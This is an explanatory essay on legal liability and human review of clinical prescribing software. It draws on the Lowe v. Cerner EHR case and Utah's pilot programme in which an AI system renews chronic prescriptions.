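A US lawsuit over a default start time shows how several parties can share responsibility for one order. In April 2016, the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea, at a Virginia hospital. She wanted staff to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon until he went home. She entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner, an EHR company that Oracle later bought.

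Booth chose "daily" and "once" from two menus. She didn't know that "once" would set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a time the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy's schedule. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The new time appeared only on the list of unsigned orders, where her order was the last of 30 and a doctor had to scroll across several screens to read every detail. Booth signed all 30 together, as the software allowed.

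Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. but missed the check due at about 9 a.m. At around 10:30, Booth found him unresponsive. He had stopped breathing properly and suffered brain damage that left him unable to walk.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, sued the hospital and Booth's employer, and they settled. She also sued Cerner for $50 million. In 2020, a federal trial court ruled for Cerner without a trial and attributed most of the alleged defects to the hospital's choices. Yeary (2020), writing on the Drug & Device Law blog, emphasized that the hospital itself had configured the system and had used it for six years before the injury.

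Two of three appeal judges disagreed. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, Keenan (2022) held that a jury could reasonably find two design defects, both in features that came from Cerner. The company had built the order screen so that the hospital could not correct the displayed start time, and had allowed doctors to sign a group of orders without reading them all. A jury could also find that Cerner should have warned its users.

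Cerner's software had federal certification for "safety-enhanced design", but that did not protect the company from a trial. Under Virginia law, a claimant can rely on government standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of consumers. Lowe relied on industry standards and consumer expectations. One of her experts cited a usability protocol from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and argued that the order screen gave inadequate feedback about what the software had done automatically. Another cited an industry standard for "forgiveness", which calls for software to help users avoid errors and recover from them.

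The ruling sent the case back for trial without deciding whether Cerner was at fault. It is not binding precedent, and one judge dissented. Boranian (2022) notes that the system correctly displayed the 10 a.m. start on the order confirmation. Cerner could argue that Booth had the information she needed, and Lowe could argue that a reasonable surgeon would not have noticed it. The appeal judges left that question to a jury. FDA's fourth criterion raises the same question.

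A similar claim could arise over an AI scribe that queues a dozen orders for one signature, especially if the note shows one drug and the order is for another.

### The doctor who follows, and the doctor who overrides

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician did not act as a reasonably careful clinician would have, and that this caused the injury. Meeting FDA's criteria does not settle either question.

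A doctor who follows bad advice can't usually defend herself just by blaming the software. If a scribe queues Bactrim after she has chosen cephalexin, a court would probably expect her to have read the order before signing it. She has a better defence if another clinic prescribed the warfarin, the record doesn't mention it, and the patient reported taking no other medicines, because a careful doctor might have made the same mistake. Lowe's settlement meant no court had to decide whether Booth was careless to sign 30 orders without reading every line.

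The fourth criterion may weaken the doctor's legal position. To keep its software out of device regulation, a company has to intend that clinicians will not rely primarily on the advice. If a doctor does rely primarily on it, the company can cite its documentation to argue that she used the product in a way it never intended.

A doctor who overrides good advice may leave evidence against herself, because the EHR may record the alert, her response and her reason. Suppose she answers an alert about prescribing Bactrim with warfarin by selecting "will monitor", never orders the clotting test, and the patient bleeds. The patient's lawyer can use the record to show that the doctor knew about the danger and what to do about it. But an override does not prove negligence, because careful doctors dismiss false alarms. The patient would also have to show that another antibiotic or a timely test would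 probably have prevented the bleed.

The record can also protect a doctor who wrote a specific reason and acted on it. "INR booked for Thursday" is much better evidence of care than a reason chosen from a menu, provided the test took place.

Fear of a lawsuit could push doctors to follow alerts they believe are wrong. Dismissing an alert leaves a record that a lawyer can find, while the harm from withholding a useful drug is often harder to trace. The same fear may discourage hospitals from removing poor alerts.

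### The hospital that configured it, and the vendor's contract

A US hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. The hospital decides which alerts to show, which boxes to tick in advance and what start times to use. Hospitals with the same drug database have widely differing Leapfrog scores, which suggests that these decisions can matter more than the product.

Switching off an alert isn't necessarily negligent. A hospital could defend the decision by showing that a committee reviewed the alert's false alarms, considered the patients at risk and kept checking for harm afterwards. It would have a weaker case if someone switched the alert off after a few complaints without recording why.

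The hospital's mistakes do not necessarily excuse the vendor. The appeal judges in *Lowe* explained that an injury can have more than one legal cause under Virginia law, so Lowe did not have to rule out other causes. A jury could blame the hospital for the 10 a.m. setting and Cerner for the screen that hid it.

Vendors could also argue in their defence that software is not a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) says that most US decisions have not treated intangible items such as computerized information as products, which would put them outside product liability law. It cites *Lowe* as a sign that the debate is far from settled.

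Contracts can also shift the cost. An EHR contract may cap what the vendor owes the hospital, or require the hospital to cover claims against the vendor. The patient did not sign the contract, so it generally can't prevent her from suing the vendor, as Lowe did. But if she wins, the hospital may have to pay for a defect it could not see or correct. A contract also doesn't protect a vendor from prosecution, as shown by the criminal case against Practice Fusion over its sponsored opioid alert.

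A hospital could ask the vendor to disclose known defects and accept responsibility for features that the hospital can't change. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small practice often has to accept the standard contract.

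## Should software ever prescribe without a clinician's review?

Most US rules on prescribing software assume that a clinician will review its advice before it affects a patient. Utah is testing whether that review is always necessary. Since January 2026, the state has let an AI system handle prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions, under a plan that would eventually remove the doctor from individual decisions.

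### The case for review

The argument for keeping the clinician has four premises:

1. The patient's record omits facts that a clinician can obtain.
2. Clinicians who review orders catch errors before they cause harm.
3. Patients have a right to a person who can explain a decision and answer for it.
4. An error in a template or a model repeats across many patients.

Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example of the first in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician works out whether the drug caused it. Software can ask about headaches too. A fair test would therefore have clinicians make a decision from the record and the patient's answers to the software, then speak to the patient and decide again. If the conversation hardly ever changed the decision for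 a cholesterol drug, the premise would fail for that drug.

Planted errors would test the second premise, as long as the clinicians are doing the same kind of review. A doctor clearing a queue of renewals at the end of the day will probably catch fewer errors than one with the patient in the room.

The third premise is a moral claim, so no experiment can prove it. But a hospital can check whether its reviewers live up to it by asking them the next day why they approved a particular order.

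The fourth premise is true, but it only weakly supports reviewing orders one at a time. Clinicians treated every patient affected by the South Australian chemotherapy error, yet it continued for months. Someone who checks the template before use, or compares many orders at once, is more likely to notice a repeated mistake.

### How the Utah programme works

Doctronic, a New York company, runs the service. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software compares the prescription with pharmacies' dispensing records from the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins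 renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the fee as $4.

The original list had 192 drugs. It excluded controlled substances and injections but included the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as ibuprofen, which adds to their bleeding risk.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, requires a doctor to review the decisions for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's reports that the threshold of 250 applies to each class of drug, which would make the first phase much longer.

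Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. That would be about 37,500 deaths, but faster renewals wouldn't prevent all of them, because his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug. Utah's reasons for the trial are similar. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped it would show where AI could lower costs and increase access in "low-risk interactions in medicine".

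The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it launched. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for its immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

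That was still true in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The agreement's first 12 months ended that month, but it could be extended once, by up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as open in November. The programme had therefore produced no evidence by October about renewals issued without a doctor checking them first.

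### What the results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal in 720 of 1,000 cases, and about 22 of those recommendations would satisfy neither doctor. It would refer the other 280 cases to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of the referrals overcautious.

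These figures probably make the renewals look safer than they were. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new drug, they may not have known that anything was missing. The results therefore leave the first premise untested.

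According to slides the State of Utah prepared for the board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the software's decisions are much like those another doctor would make from the same information. But as the American College of Physicians (2026) told the board, agreement alone does not show that a tool is safe to use independently. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

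Later figures from the public radio station KUER, cited by Nonalgorithmic, show that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The gap between this and the 72% may mean that many requests ended before the AI reached a recommendation, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm that. Doctronic reports no adverse events. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of such harm could be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three, and harm from a drug that should have been stopped may take months to appear.

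### Objections to review, and replies

People are poor at checking machines that are usually right, and reviewers find fewer errors as the software improves. Suppose 10 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, and a doctor who spends 30 seconds on each renewal catches three of the errors. She spends nearly three hours per error caught. If only one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and she still catches 30% of errors, she spends about 28 hours per error caught.

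A defender of review can reply that those patients are still better off, and that better information and planted errors can help clinicians catch more mistakes. That reply is convincing for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, where one caught error may well be worth 28 hours, but much less so for an allergy spray.

Another objection is that review can become a signature that mainly gives the patient someone to blame. Utah's agreement goes further and separates the name from the review. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the "named prescriber" and who never deals with the patient. Utah has since let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that these will also carry a clinician's name, although no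 person writes them. A patient who sees that name could reasonably think the clinician made the decision.

The best reply is that signing without real review is a reason to fix review or to be honest about its absence. An order that nobody reviewed should be labeled as unreviewed, and the company should be accountable for it. Doctronic's position on liability was contradictory. It bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement itself preserves a patient's right to sue the company, but Michelle Mello of Stanford considers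 the contract unclear about what Doctronic owes injured patients, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Delay harms patients too. Someone who runs out of a blood pressure drug and can't see a doctor for weeks may be safer with an unreviewed renewal than with none. The policy office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also points out that in ordinary renewals, a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review.

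But most of that delay comes from waiting for an appointment, and Doctronic's patients already avoid the appointment even with a doctor reviewing each renewal. Removing the review would save only the time between the AI's recommendation and the doctor's approval. Utah could largely settle this point by publishing that time. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill without the prescriber, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

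The hardest objection to answer is that the model may be better than the clinician checking it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's. The company's evidence doesn't support that claim. In its study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%, but the visits weren't prescription renewals, and agreement with clinicians doesn't show that the AI outperforms them. The objection still applies to any model that is better than its reviewer, because a doctor who overrules it makes care worse. In Utah, when the AI and the first doctor disagreed, a second doctor usually agreed with the AI.

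A reviewer can improve on a model that outperforms her on average if she has information the model lacks, such as that the patient has surgery next week. To find out whether reviewers do this often enough, researchers would have to compare patients' health under the model alone, a doctor alone and the two together. Measuring how often the model agrees with doctors isn't enough, because a correct recommendation would count as an error whenever the doctor was wrong.

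### Criticism in the New England Journal of Medicine

The legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh criticized the programme in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* reports that Gerke raises two legal questions. The first is whether the software is a medical device. If it is, FDA would normally have to review it before use, and the exception for decision support is hard to claim when no professional reviews the advice. The second is whether federal law allows AI to prescribe at all, since it requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorize a refill. Gerke takes this to mean a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would change the definition of a practitioner.

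Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. A named prescriber who has never seen a request has hardly authorized it, though a supporter might argue otherwise. FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That makes enforcement unlikely for now without making the renewals lawful.

The three also doubt the clinical benefit of automatic renewal. Patients miss medicines because of side effects, cost, complicated regimens and poor understanding, and automatic renewal addresses none of these. Gerke accepts that it may help some patients but warns that people's health changes and that including drugs that need individualized doses would be dangerous.

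The state's own memo supports the point about changing health, noting that dispensing data can leave out information such as kidney tests, blood pressure, pregnancy and a hospital letter stopping the drug. Officials still decided not to require the full record, partly because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, they describe kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and ask for a blood test around the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. They also propose asking about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban and removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. HealthDay reports that the state dropped two drugs.

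The doctor who wrote the original prescription gets no alert about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although the refill appears in Surescripts data.

### Three levels of review

How much review an order needs depends on how quickly a mistake does harm and whether someone can reverse it. The judgments in this table are based on those two factors and the evidence so far.

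| | Every order reviewed | Flagged orders reviewed, others audited at random | No individual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | Right for a new system | Reasonable later, for drugs that need no recent test | Perhaps for drugs also sold without a prescription |
| New interacting drug | Needed | Too risky if the record may be incomplete | Not justified |
| Chemotherapy plan | Needed, by more than one person | Useful only as an extra check | Not justified |

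For a routine renewal, the patient has already taken the drug, and there is often time to correct a mistake. To justify reviewing every order indefinitely, a health system would need to show that reviewers catch enough planted errors to make the time worthwhile. To review only flagged orders, it would need a trial that compares this approach with doctor-reviewed renewals and counts hospital admissions, missed doses and drugs that someone should have stopped. It would also have to check unflagged renewals against the full record, because the problems the software missed would be among them.

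At Doctronic's pace of fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, collecting such evidence through an audit of 3,000 renewals would take almost four years.

Utah's newer agreements set pass marks, unlike the Doctronic agreement. Legion, which has a second renewal programme, must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fail. Under such a pass mark, though, a trivial disagreement counts as much as a lethal one. Nolla needs only 95% agreement, but it must also never fail to refer a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). That is a better rule, but a short trial can't test it well. If only five of the first 100 patients should be referred, software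 that catches all five could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run.

Random audits find repeated errors much more reliably than isolated ones. If a faulty update causes the same mistake in 40 renewals, a 5% sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If a mistake affects only one patient, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Abandoning individual review altogether would therefore require proof that isolated errors are rare and mild, and some other way to detect a faulty update.

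A new interacting drug can harm the patient within days. When the woman on warfarin needs an antibiotic, someone has to choose between alternatives, and a doctor is usually already involved, so review adds little delay. Reviewing only flagged orders would require evidence that the software flags nearly every dangerous combination, measured against medication histories taken directly from patients. Dropping review would require a large trial in which patients treated without it were harmed no more than those under doctors' care. The Nairobi trial doesn't provide this, because it tested advice to clinicians who still made the decision.

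Chemotherapy doses are set for each patient, and the harm from a wrong dose may be irreversible. A hospital that treats 500 patients a year would need six years to audit 3,000 plans, and the protocols would change in the meantime. It would do better to plant errors in test plans for the oncologist, pharmacist and nurse to find. Software could flag doses that depart from the protocol for them to check. A random audit after treatment may protect later patients, but not the person who has already received the wrong dose.

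Permission for one kind of order can also spread to others. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, expects AI to start with narrow uses and gain permissions as evidence accumulates. But a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of safety with insulin, where a wrong dose can kill within hours, so each addition needs its own test.
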